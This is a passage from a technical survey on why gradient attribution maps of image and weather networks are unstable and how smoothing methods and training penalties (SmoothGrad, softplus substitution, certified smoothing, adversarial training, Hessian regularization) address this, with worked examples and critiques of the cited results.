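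They added random noise to that channel and compared the gradient maps. In one example, the noise changed the prediction by only about 1%, but the attribution moved to nearby locations. Essafouri and colleagues argue that noise usually shifts the bright areas of a map instead of making each point brighter or darker at random, so averaging maps point by point blurs those areas. They also report that the shift grows when the model makes several forecasts in a row, each based on the last, because the gradient must pass back through every step.

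Max pooling, a common operation in convolutional networks, can move a gradient in this way. It keeps only the largest value in a small window and sends the whole gradient to that value's position. Suppose two neighbouring positions in a window have values of 1.00 and 0.98. If noise raises the smaller value by 0.03, the output rises by 1%, from 1.00 to 1.01, but the entire gradient moves to the other position.

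Attention can do the same more gradually. Suppose a position attends to two others with weights 0.88 and 0.12, and their values are 1.00 and 1.02. If noise swaps the weights, the output rises by only about 1.5%, but the derivative with respect to the first value falls from 0.88 to 0.12, and the derivative with respect to the second rises from 0.12 to 0.88. Both examples require two positions with similar contents, which is common in images and weather fields.

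Essafouri and colleagues give a more general but weaker argument about attention. They cite a proof that self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, and they model the positions as particles that gather into clusters, so that different noise can lead to different clusters. The proof depends on inputs of unlimited size, but their particles move on a sphere, which is bounded, and a smooth function on a bounded set always has a finite Lipschitz constant. That constant may be large enough to cause the instability they describe, but they don't show that it is. They call this part of the paper diagnostic rather than formal.

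Vision transformers do not seem to be much smoother than convolutional networks. Choi and colleagues found that confidence rose about as steadily along the standard Integrated Gradients path in both. This is only a rough indication of local linearity, because a score can rise steadily without being linear.

Results from image and weather models are hard to carry over to language models. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a vector called an embedding. Gradient attributions differentiate with respect to these embeddings, but a small step from an embedding usually leads to a vector that corresponds to no token. The smallest real change replaces a whole token, and the Hessian at the original embedding may not predict how the gradient changes over that distance. Researchers measuring gradient noise in a language model must therefore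 choose between small artificial steps and large realistic ones, and stability under one doesn't imply stability under the other.

### Is an unstable attribution wrong?

Dombrowski and colleagues treat unstable maps as a defect. They are concerned about doctors who rely on a map when making a clinical decision. If two scans look identical and receive the same diagnosis, but their maps highlight different tissue, the doctor can't act on both. Ghorbani and colleagues raise the same concern about choosing where to take a biopsy.

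But Ghorbani and colleagues also defend the methods. A saliency map measures how sensitive the network is to tiny changes at one input, and the map for a perturbed input correctly measures the sensitivity there. On this view, the maps are unstable because the network is. Two inputs having the same score doesn't refute this. In the max-pooling example, the output stayed almost the same while the position that determined it changed.

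Whether the defence succeeds depends on how large a change the user cares about. In the kinked classifier, the gradient is $(1, 0)$ at $(0, 0.9)$ and $(1, -4)$ at $(0, 1.1)$. Raising feature 2 by 0.1 has no effect at the lower input and reduces the score by 0.4 at the upper one, which matches the gradients. The attributions disagree because the classifier uses feature 2 only above the kink.

The rippled line has an equally unstable gradient. If its derivatives held over a 0.1 increase in $x$, the score would rise by 0.66 from $x = 1$ but fall by 0.89 from $x = 1.002$. The score actually rises by between 0.08 and 0.12 in both cases, so the derivatives are inaccurate for any change that could affect the class.

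The gradient Lipschitz constant gives a distance over which a map is guaranteed to be useful. For a step of length $\delta$ along the gradient, the relative error of the predicted change in score is at most

$$\frac{L\,\delta}{2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|}.$$

With a gradient of length 3 and $L = 40$, the prediction is guaranteed to be within 10% only for steps of up to 0.015. High curvature therefore makes a map easier to manipulate and shortens the distance over which it is guaranteed to be accurate.

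The experiment with the dog and the cat doesn't settle the dispute. Dombrowski and colleagues compared the maps, the images and the outputs, but that comparison doesn't show whether visibly changing the pixels in the cat-shaped area would have altered the prediction for the manipulated photograph. If it would have, the network had come to depend on those pixels. Otherwise, the map was accurate only for changes too small to matter to anyone asking why the network classified the photograph as a dog.

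## Smoothing an explanation after the model is trained

Two methods can make a gradient map more stable without retraining the network. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Softplus substitution replaces the network's ReLUs with softplus, a smooth function, when computing the explanation. Both in effect take the gradient of a smoother function than the network, so their value depends on whether that function classifies inputs in the same way as the network.

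### SmoothGrad as the gradient of a blurred score

Smilkov and colleagues define SmoothGrad as

$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x + \eta_k), \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise width. With many samples, this approaches the expected gradient under the noise. Now blur the score itself by averaging it over the same noise:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \int f(x + \eta)\,q_\sigma(\eta)\,d\eta.$$

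The noise density $q_\sigma$ doesn't depend on $x$, so the derivative acts only on $f$:

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \int \nabla f(x + \eta)\,q_\sigma(\eta)\,d\eta.$$

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side, so it is an ordinary saliency map of $f_\sigma$ instead of $f$. Wang and colleagues prove the identity in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*. It holds despite the kinks of a ReLU network, because the noisy input lands exactly on a kink with probability zero.

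Smoothing helps with a function like $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, a rippled line whose derivative oscillates between $-9$ and $11$. Averaging the derivative over Gaussian input noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies an oscillation of frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$. With $\sigma = 0.003$, the amplitude falls from 10 to 0.11, and the underlying slope of 1 is unchanged.

The identity holds only for signed gradients. If a program takes the absolute value of each noisy map before averaging, the rippled line gets an attribution of about 6.4 instead of 1, because the positive and negative swings no longer cancel. Taking absolute values after averaging avoids this.

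Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their pictures beyond 50 samples, but the value at a single pixel can take more samples to settle. For the rippled line, the individual derivatives have a standard deviation of about 7, so an average of 50 is still off by about 1, as much as the slope it is meant to estimate.

In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images by eye and found SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. They also acknowledged that the sharpening might have another cause, such as noise affecting different textures differently.

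### How the noise width limits instability

Blurring makes the gradient Lipschitz constant finite even if the original gradient jumps. If the score never exceeds $F$ in absolute value, Wang and colleagues show that the smoothed gradient changes by at most

$$\frac{2F}{\sigma^2}$$

per unit of distance. The reason is that both derivatives in the Hessian of $f_\sigma$ can move from the score to the noise density. The Hessian then depends on the values of $f$, and its roughness no longer matters. For a probability, $F = 1$, so the limit is 200 at a width of 0.1 and 2 at a width of 1.

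The bound doesn't cover logits, because they have no fixed maximum. A related bound does cover them if their gradient is never longer than $M$. The smoothed gradient then changes by at most $0.8M/\sigma$ per unit of distance in the input. For the kinked classifier, $f = x_1 + 2 - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$, the actual maximum is $1.6/\sigma$.

Wang and colleagues also derive a noise width above which SmoothGrad's upper bound falls below the saliency map's. Comparing upper bounds doesn't prove that SmoothGrad is more stable, and their bound for the saliency map relies on the faulty argument from steepness. Their experiments are better evidence. Under attack, SmoothGrad and a version of it with uniform noise changed less than saliency maps and Integrated Gradients did on most measures.

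### Uniform noise and certificates

Uniform noise gives equal weight to every point within a radius $r$ of the input. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, try to use this to certify that no change to the input up to a given size can rotate the attribution by more than a stated angle.

Suppose the input moves by $\varepsilon$. The balls around the old and new inputs overlap, and gradients in the overlap contribute equally to both averages. Let $V$ be the volume of one ball and $U$ the volume that belongs to exactly one of the two. If no gradient is longer than $M$, the averages differ by at most $MU/V$. Wang and Kong's theorem then says that the cosine between the smoothed attributions $h(x)$ and $h(x')$ is at least

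$$T = \frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2 + M^2U^2/V^2}}.$$

This is the cosine when the attribution changes at right angles to $h(x)$. A change that points partly against $h(x)$ turns the attribution further, so the theorem is false as stated. For example, suppose the score is $|x_1|$ and the two inputs are at $x_1 = r$ and $x_1 = -r$. Their balls only touch, and the smoothed gradients are opposite, so the cosine is −1, but the formula gives $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$.

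The overlap argument does support a weaker guarantee. If $MU/V$ is smaller than $\|h(x)\|$, the cosine is at least

$$\sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{MU}{V\,\|h(x)\|}\right)^2}.$$

Because $\|h(x)\|$ can't exceed $M$, the balls must overlap by more than half. In high dimensions that requires a large radius. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the radius is about 10 for MNIST digits and about 144 for photographs with 150,000 colour values. Wang and Kong used radii between 0.5 and 3.5, so none of the certificates they report for MNIST or ImageNet holds after the correction. They attacked 200,000 MNIST images for each setting without breaking the stated limit, but this doesn't prove that the limit holds.

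Their measurements don't depend on the theorem. On CIFAR-10, they attacked maps smoothed over a radius of 0.5 and computed the rank correlation between the maps before and after the attack. For a standard network, smoothing raised the correlation from 0.17 to 0.38 for Integrated Gradients but only from 0.15 to 0.17 for the saliency map. For two of the three networks trained to resist attacks, smoothing made both kinds of map less stable. The correlation for one network's saliency maps fell from 0.47 to 0.42. Smoothing also did little to improve how well the maps located the right object. A test on 5,000 ImageNet images scored how much positive attribution fell on the right picture in a grid. Plain Integrated Gradients scored 0.402, compared with 0.409 with uniform noise and 0.411 with Gaussian noise.

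### Softplus substitution

Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the network's units instead of its input. They keep the trained weights, replace each ReLU with softplus at a low sharpness $b$, and compute the explanation from the altered network. The method follows from their theorem that the curvature limit is proportional to $b$. They found that a $b$ of around 1 worked well. The original network still makes the prediction.

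In their experiments, lowering $b$ brought the map of a manipulated image back toward the map of the original image for all six explanation methods they had attacked. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but that map was much harder to change. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but typically needs 10 to 50 forward and backward passes, while softplus substitution needs one.

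For a single ReLU, the two methods are the same up to the shape of the noise. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when its input $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so its average slope under noise is the probability that the noisy input is positive. For noise with a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian, that probability is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-bz}},$$

which is exactly the slope of $\mathrm{softplus}_b$. Dombrowski and colleagues match this to Gaussian noise of width about $1.74/b$. If the ReLU's input is $w^\top x$, the weights stretch the noise, and the matching softplus has sharpness $b/\|w\|$.

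In deeper networks, adding noise to the input is no longer equivalent to using softplus, because the noise reaches different units in different amounts, while softplus smooths every unit by the same rule. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the two methods still produced similar-looking maps.

Softplus substitution also has a weakness that SmoothGrad lacks. The same $b$ can smooth two networks differently even when they compute the same function. For example, the term $4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$ in the kinked classifier equals $0.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10(x_2 - 1))$, but $\mathrm{softplus}_{10}$ in the second version bends as sharply as $\mathrm{softplus}_{100}$ in the first. A value of $b$ that works for one network may therefore do almost nothing for another.

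*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) offers a way to set the softness of each ReLU separately. It describes the backward pass as a game in which a player at each ReLU either stops or continues. The usual gradient corresponds to a deterministic choice. Rewarding the player for randomising gives the softplus slope, while adding Gaussian noise to the payoff the player sees gives the slope of a Gaussian-blurred ReLU. One of the paper's methods passes a mean and a variance through the network and uses them to soften each ReLU according to how uncertain its input is. This accounts for the noise reaching each unit without sampling many noisy copies of the input.

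### The kinked classifier after smoothing

At $(0, 0.9)$ the nearest boundary piece has a normal along $(1, -4)$, while the raw gradient is $(1, 0)$. Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ changes the gradient to

$$\left(1,\; -4\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_2 - 1}{\sigma}\right)\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For softplus, the slope $1/(1 + e^{-b(x_2 - 1)})$ replaces $\Phi$. The table also gives the score of the smoothed function, which is 2 before smoothing.

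| Smoothing | Gradient at (0, 0.9) | Cosine with the normal | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 0.24 | 2.00 |
| Noise, width 0.1 | (1, −0.63) | 0.72 | 1.97 |
| Noise, width 1 | (1, −1.84) | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Softplus, $b = 50$ | (1, −0.03) | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Softplus, $b = 10$ | (1, −1.08) | 0.88 | 1.87 |
| Softplus, $b = 1$ | (1, −1.90) | 0.97 | −0.58 |

Smoothing helps because some noisy copies of the input fall on the far side of the kink and contribute the gradient from that side. With $b = 50$, the bend is too narrow to include the input, so almost nothing changes.

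In the last row, the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the right piece of boundary, but it belongs to a function that puts the input in the opposite class. The same happens with SmoothGrad once its width exceeds about 1.4. The good direction is also partly luck. With very wide smoothing, the gradient approaches $(1, -2)$ at every input, which happens to have a cosine of 0.98 with the slanted piece's normal but only 0.45 with the vertical piece's.

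Smoothing can make explanations less accurate for inputs near the vertical piece. At $(0, -5)$ the raw gradient is right. A noise width of 1 does not change it, but a width of 10 lowers the cosine to 0.67 and the smoothed score to about −4.7, which changes the class. At $(-1.5, 0)$ the raw gradient is also right, but even a width of 1 lowers the cosine to 0.84. The best width for one input can therefore make the explanation of another less accurate.

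### Choosing the width

The noise must be wide enough to sample the bends that affect the decision, but not so wide that it averages over unrelated parts of the model. For Inception-v3, Smilkov and colleagues preferred a width of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and noted that the ideal width depends on the image.

Across 150,000 colour values between 0 and 1, such noise has a typical length of 39 to 77, far more than the distance to the nearest boundary of a standard network. Along any one fixed direction, though, the noise moves the image by only about 0.1 to 0.2. The danger comes from the number of directions. For a smooth score and a small width,

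$$f_\sigma(x) - f(x) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H,$$

and the trace adds up the curvature in all of them. Slight curvature in thousands of directions can shift the score a lot, even if the score bends little in each. A cheap check is to average the scores of the noisy copies, which the network computes anyway. If the average favours a different class, SmoothGrad is explaining a function that disagrees with the network.

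Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, tested a wide range of widths. Their method, SmoothTaylor, multiplies the gradient at each noisy copy $z$ by the displacement from that copy to the input before averaging:

$$\mathrm{ST}_i(x) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big(x_i - z_i^{(r)}\big)\,\frac{\partial f(z^{(r)})}{\partial x_i}.$$

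They explained 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replaced the patches that each map ranked highest with random values, and measured the area under the curve of the remaining class score. A lower area means that the map found pixels the network needed. They also measured how much each map varied between neighbouring pixels at several resolutions. These are their results with 100 samples, with widths in units of the normalised pixel values:

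| Noise width | Area, DenseNet121 | Area, ResNet152 | Variation, DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 23.60 | 23.14 | 1.53 |
| 0.01 | 23.90 | 23.46 | 1.57 |
| 0.1 | 22.03 | 21.44 | 1.43 |
| 0.3 | 21.24 | 20.83 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 21.25 | 21.00 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 21.88 | 22.16 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 23.54 | 24.48 | 1.19 |

Goh and colleagues argue that small noise widths fail because ReLU networks have linear regions. If the noise stays within the input's region, every sample has the same gradient, so there is nothing to average out. This is true of SmoothGrad, which then gives the saliency map. But SmoothTaylor also multiplies each derivative by an average of random displacements, which within a linear region is close to zero and has a random sign. Its map is then the saliency map with extra noise, and with unlimited samples every feature of a linear model would get an attribution of zero. The poor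 scores at small widths may therefore be due more to SmoothTaylor than to averaging gradients.

A smooth map does not show that the width is right. At the upper end of the table, between widths of 0.3 and 1, the DenseNet maps became smoother while the patches they selected became less important to the network. Goh and colleagues saw the same conflict when they chose a width for each image. Picking the smoothest map gave an area of 22.14 for DenseNet121, worse than the 21.19 from a fixed width of 0.3 with the same 150 samples. Picking the width by the area itself gave 19.55, but this used the same measure to select the width and to evaluate the result.

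A wide noise distribution also produces inputs that could never occur. A black pixel has the lowest possible value, so half of its noisy copies fall outside the valid range, however narrow the noise is. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these copies add noise to the map, and puts their share as high as 12.6%. Clipping the pixels would keep them valid but make the noise lopsided, so the average would no longer be the gradient of a Gaussian-blurred score.

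Other variants change what the method measures. NoiseGrad, for example, adds the noise to the network's weights, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean. VarGrad therefore measures how much the gradient varies for each feature, which may have little to do with how much the feature matters. It gives zero for every feature of a linear model because the model's gradient is the same everywhere.

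### Attributions as low-pass filters

Noise averaging suppresses rapid variation, which makes it a low-pass filter. The gradient has the opposite effect, as it multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $\omega$. Together they multiply it by

$$\omega\,e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2},$$

which is largest at $\omega = 1/\sigma$. The width therefore selects the scale of variation that SmoothGrad emphasises, and two widths can give two different maps that are each correct for their own scale.

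Mehrpanah and colleagues extend this view to many attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, and treat each as the gradient of an explicit or implicit surrogate model. They measure how fine-grained a map is by its expected frequency,

$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega,$$

where $S$ is the map's power spectrum, scaled to add up to one. It records how much of the map consists of broad patches and how much of fine speckle. They first replace the map's values with ranks, so the overall size of the gradient doesn't matter.

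The frequencies in this formula describe variation across the image, whereas noise averaging filters how the score varies as pixel values change. For example, a linear classifier whose weights alternate between 1 and −1 in a chessboard pattern has a saliency map that is as fine-grained as possible. But its score has no curvature, so SmoothGrad would leave the map unchanged at any noise width.

Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that when neighbouring features are highly correlated, as in images, how quickly high frequencies decay in a network's score determines how quickly high frequencies decay across its gradient map. A network whose score has sharper transitions should therefore have a more speckled map.

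The proof replaces the trained network with a kernel model, which builds its score from bumps centred on training examples. It then compares one training image with the image to be explained. Where the two have equal pixel values, a kernel with a sharp peak makes the gradient change abruptly. If pixel values vary smoothly across the image, the difference between the two images changes roughly linearly with position near such a place, and the kernel's sharpness carries over to the map. This assumption fails at the edges of objects, and the kernel model only approximates a trained network of ordinary width.

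Their experiments support the theorem for simple networks. They trained small convolutional networks with softplus at different values of $b$ on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two image sizes of Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), repeating each setting with ten random seeds. Average expected frequency rose with $b$ in all four cases. They stopped training at a set accuracy so that they could compare equally accurate networks. When they trained for longer, the networks with lower $b$ ended up less accurate and the trend in the spectra was less clear.

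They also compared attribution methods on 1,000 images. The first two columns are for small convolutional networks on Imagenette, and the other two for pretrained ImageNet models.

| Method | ReLU network | Softplus network, $b = 0.9$ | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.196 | 0.247 | 0.221 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.205 | 0.253 | 0.221 |
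| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.202 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.204 | 0.254 | 0.224 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.177 | 0.133 | 0.181 |

The softplus network's plain gradient is much less fine-grained than any attribution map of the ReLU network, and SmoothGrad hardly changes it. Unlike Dombrowski and colleagues, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained this network with softplus from the start, so its gradient describes the model that makes the predictions.

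On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM halves the expected frequency, which is unsurprising because it enlarges a coarse grid from a late layer. Guided backpropagation raises the expected frequency, so not every method acts as a low-pass filter in practice.

On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, every method except Grad-CAM stays within 0.002 of the saliency map. The model's activation function, GELU, is smooth like softplus, but that doesn't seem to explain the small differences. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the same architecture on Imagenette with each activation, the ReLU version had the lower expected frequency (0.239 against 0.248), which is the opposite of what the theorem would suggest.

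### Does a change in frequency mean a loss of faithfulness?

Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the gradient of the network and that of the surrogate, added up over the data:

$$G = \int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla\tilde f(x)\|^2\,dx.$$

The surrogate is often only implicit, so they use the absolute change in expected frequency as a stand-in. By this measure, Grad-CAM has the largest gap on ResNet-50, at 0.130, compared with 0.017 for SmoothGrad. They say Grad-CAM consistently has the largest gap across architectures, but SmoothGrad's is slightly larger on the small ReLU network (0.104 against 0.097).

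A large change in frequency proves that a method altered the map, but a small change is only weak evidence that the map is faithful. Shifting a whole map sideways, from the dog to the sofa, leaves its power spectrum the same, so the measured gap is zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues list this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage over comparing pixels. It may be an advantage for judging texture, but not for finding out which object the network used. Guided backpropagation also has a gap of zero on the softplus network and on ViT-B/16, although it discards negative values during the backward pass and, as Wang and colleagues warn, may not be sensitive to the model at all.

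The exact gap has a different problem, because it uses the raw gradient as the correct answer. In the kinked classifier, noise of width 1 at $(0, 0.9)$ adds 3.4 to the gap even though it improves the explanation, raising its cosine with the boundary normal from 0.24 to 0.97. Noise of width 10 at $(0, -5)$ ruins a correct explanation but adds only 1.2. The gap measures how far an explanation is from the local rate of change, which is the right standard only for questions about very small changes to the input.

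### When noise moves the attribution

Averaging works best when noise makes each pixel's attribution fluctuate around a fixed value. It works badly when noise moves the bright areas of the attribution map, as in the weather model that Essafouri and colleagues studied.

Suppose half of the noisy maps have a single peak at position 10 and the other half at position 14. Averaging them gives two peaks of half the height. Essafouri and colleagues propose an alternative, WassersteinGrad, which treats each map as a pile of sand and looks for the pile that takes the least work to rearrange into all the others, where the work grows as the square of the distance. In this example, the result is close to a single peak at position 12. They report that the method improved faithfulness, robustness and sparsity over the usual gradient methods on regional weather data.

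The method has to take absolute values first because it works only with non-negative values. Its result therefore loses the sign of each effect and is no longer the gradient of a blurred score. It may also highlight a place where the forecast never depended on the input, such as position 12, which was blank in every noisy map. A compromise position is sensible for a storm whose exact location is uncertain, but in a photograph with two separate objects it could fall on the background between them. SmoothGrad's two half-height peaks look less tidy, but they correctly show that the score is sensitive to one place under some of the noise and to the other under the rest.

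In transformers, such jumps can occur when attention switches from one position to another. For vision transformers, *Playing the Network Backward* avoids differentiating through that switch by holding the attention weights fixed at their values for the input and following only the content they pass on. On ViT-B/16, this gave a localisation score of 0.711, compared with 0.624 when the gradient also passed through the attention block. Changes in the attention weights during the backward pass can't make the resulting map jump, but the map also leaves out how the input determined where the model attended.

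## Training classifiers whose gradients change slowly

SmoothGrad and softplus substitution explain a smoother function than the network that makes the predictions. A developer can instead train the network itself so that its gradient changes slowly. The plain gradient then needs no averaging and describes the deployed model.

Retraining a network to make its gradients change more slowly produces a different model, which may rely on different features and be less accurate. An auditor who wants to know why last year's model rejected a loan application can't find out from a smoother replacement. Someone who has only the finished model can't use these methods.

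### Adversarial training

With weights $\theta$ and loss $\ell$, the objective of adversarial training is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right].$$

Projected gradient descent approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

This tends to shrink and straighten the gradient. For short steps, a second-order expansion limits the amount by which an attack can raise the loss to about

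$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\| + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\max_i|\xi_i|,$$

where the $\xi_i$ are the eigenvalues of the loss's input Hessian. Lowering the worst-case loss therefore puts pressure on both the length of the gradient and the curvature. Wang and colleagues, who give this argument, add that the second term contributes very little, so adversarial training should shorten the gradient more than it straightens it.

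However, a steady prediction doesn't guarantee a smooth gradient. Suppose the loss contains a ripple $0.01\sin(1000x)$. The ripple adds at most 0.01 to the loss wherever the attack moves the input, so removing it would improve the training objective by no more than 0.01. But it makes the derivative swing by 10 in each direction. The expansion above doesn't capture this because it holds only for steps much shorter than the ripple's wavelength, which is about 0.006. Keeping the predicted class constant within the ball is an even weaker requirement, because it constrains only the sign of the logit difference.

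In practice, adversarial training has made maps much harder to manipulate. In 2020, Wang and colleagues attacked the attributions of two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a standard one and one trained against changes of up to 8 levels out of 255 per pixel. Averaged over attacks of different strengths, the rank correlation between the original and altered maps rose from 0.58 to 0.90 for gradient times input and from 0.63 to 0.96 for Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad on the standard network reached only 0.69. Retraining therefore did far more than averaging, at least for this network and these attacks. (Robust models' gradients may also be closer to the boundary normal, although the evidence for that is weak.)

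### Penalising the Hessian

Adversarial training reduces curvature only as a side effect. Smooth Surface Regularization, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds a curvature penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell(x,y;\theta) + \beta s \max_i \xi_i\right].$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $s$ is a constant that brings it to the same scale as the loss.

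In a ReLU network, the Hessian of every logit is zero inside a linear region, so a penalty on it would do nothing. But the loss passes the logits through the softmax, which is curved everywhere. Let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the gradients of the logits, and $p$ the vector of class probabilities. Inside a linear region, the Hessian of the loss is

$$H = W\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)W^\top.$$

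For a CIFAR-10 image, $H$ has 3,072 rows and columns, so computing its eigenvalues for every training image would be slow. However, $H$ equals $BB^\top$ for a matrix $B$ with one column per class, so it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the 10-by-10 matrix $B^\top B$.

The two-class case makes it easier to see what the penalty measures. With logit difference $f$ and probability $p$ for the predicted class,

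$$H = p(1-p)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top,$$

and the leading eigenvalue is $p(1-p)\|\nabla f\|^2$. So the penalty is the squared length of the gradient, with extra weight on uncertain predictions. It contains no information about nearby kinks. In the kinked classifier, the penalty at $(0, 0.9)$ is 0.105, and it would be the same if the kink were 100 units away instead of 0.1.

The penalty can still help, because shorter gradients on both sides of a kink limit how much the gradient can jump there. But the penalty can also fall without improving the map. Multiplying the logits by 5 doesn't change any predicted class or the direction of any gradient, yet it lowers the penalty at $(0, 0.9)$ from 0.105 to 0.001, because the prediction becomes more confident. The same scaling also lowers the loss on correctly classified images.

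Wang and colleagues compared this penalty with adversarial training and with IG-NORM, a 2019 method that penalises the change an attack can cause in Integrated Gradients. They used a 20-layer ResNet and attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images. The first two columns give the average rank correlation between the original and altered maps.

| Training | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Training accuracy | Hours per epoch |
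|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.62 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Smooth Surface Regularization | 0.74 | 0.79 | 81.2% | 0.18 |
| Adversarial training | 0.67 | 0.77 | 82.9% | 0.24 |
| IG-NORM | 0.92 | 0.95 | 49.5% | 0.44 |

IG-NORM produced by far the most stable maps, but this stability is of little use because the network misclassified half of its training images. Strengthening the curvature penalty by raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.9 also lowered training accuracy, from 81% to 62% after 25 epochs, and did not always make the maps more stable.

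The comparison is unfair to adversarial training. Wang and colleagues allowed perturbations of Euclidean length 0.25 for images with pixel values from 0 to 255, equivalent to about 0.001 for pixel values from 0 to 1. A network learns little from perturbations that small. They mention that adversarial training gave much more stable attributions when they rescaled the pixels to between 0 and 1, but they left this result out of the main comparison. Smooth Surface Regularization may therefore have performed better only because the perturbations used in adversarial training were so small.

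A 2019 method, MMR, pushes the borders of the network's linear regions away from the training images, so that the gradient is exactly constant within a larger ball around each image. At the time, methods with such guarantees did not scale to large networks.

### Smoothing the feature maps

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combines adversarial training with a smoothing layer. Its theory concerns the single unit discussed earlier, $f(x) = H(w^\top x)$, where $H$ is now the activation function and the saliency map changes by at most $\max|H''|\,\|w\|^2$ per unit of distance. If the input moves from $x$ to $x'$, Integrated Gradients with baseline $u$ changes by at most

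$$\left(\max|H'|\,\|w\| + \tfrac12\max|H''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x-u\|\right)\|x'-x\|.$$

The first term comes from the change in each feature's distance from the baseline, and the second comes from the change in the average slope along the path. For softplus with $b = 10$ and weights $(3, 1)$, the limit per unit of distance is $3.2 + 12.5\,\|x-u\|$, compared with 25 for the saliency map.

These bounds do little to explain why bright pixels move in the maps of deep networks, because curvature in a single unit can't change the relative importance of the features. This also holds for Integrated Gradients, since each feature's attribution is proportional to $(x_i - u_i)w_i$.

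The smoothing layer takes a set of feature maps $A$ from an early layer, blurs each with a fixed 3-by-3 Gaussian filter $\mathcal{G}$, recombines the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the originals:

$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}(\mathcal{G}(A)).$$

The blur may soften kinks, but because it is linear, it doesn't remove them. Neighbouring units switch on at slightly different inputs, so averaging nine of them can replace one large jump in the gradient with several smaller ones. The original feature maps also pass through the layer, so fine detail can still reach the output.

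The researchers trained three models on each of Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette: a standard model, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with the smoothing layer after the first block. Adversarial training could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on the first two datasets and 1/255 on Imagenette. They averaged the attribution measures over 1,000 images per dataset that all three models classified correctly.

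The Gini index measures sparsity. It is 0 if every pixel has the same attribution and close to 1 if a single pixel has nearly all of it. Relative output stability compares the change in the attribution map with the change in the logits, and lower values are meant to be better. Each cell gives the values for the standard model, the adversarially trained one and the one with smoothing, in that order.

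| Measure | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 |
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 9.5 / 67.7 / 66.8 | 4.8 / 54.3 / 53.9 | 1.6 / 12.2 / 13.5 |
| Gini index, saliency map | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Gini index, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.66 / 0.67 |
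| Relative output stability, saliency map | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |
| Relative output stability, Integrated Gradients | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about ten points on the two easier datasets. On Imagenette it lowered accuracy by 25 points, and accuracy under attack still rose only to 12.2%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Smoothing lowered accuracy there by another four points.

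The maps became sparser, and they changed less when the researchers added Gaussian noise to the images. Smoothing made them even more stable under noise, especially on Imagenette. But adversarial training worsened relative output stability in every case, and smoothing recovered only part of the loss. For saliency maps, it recovered about two thirds on Fashion-MNIST and almost none on CIFAR-10.

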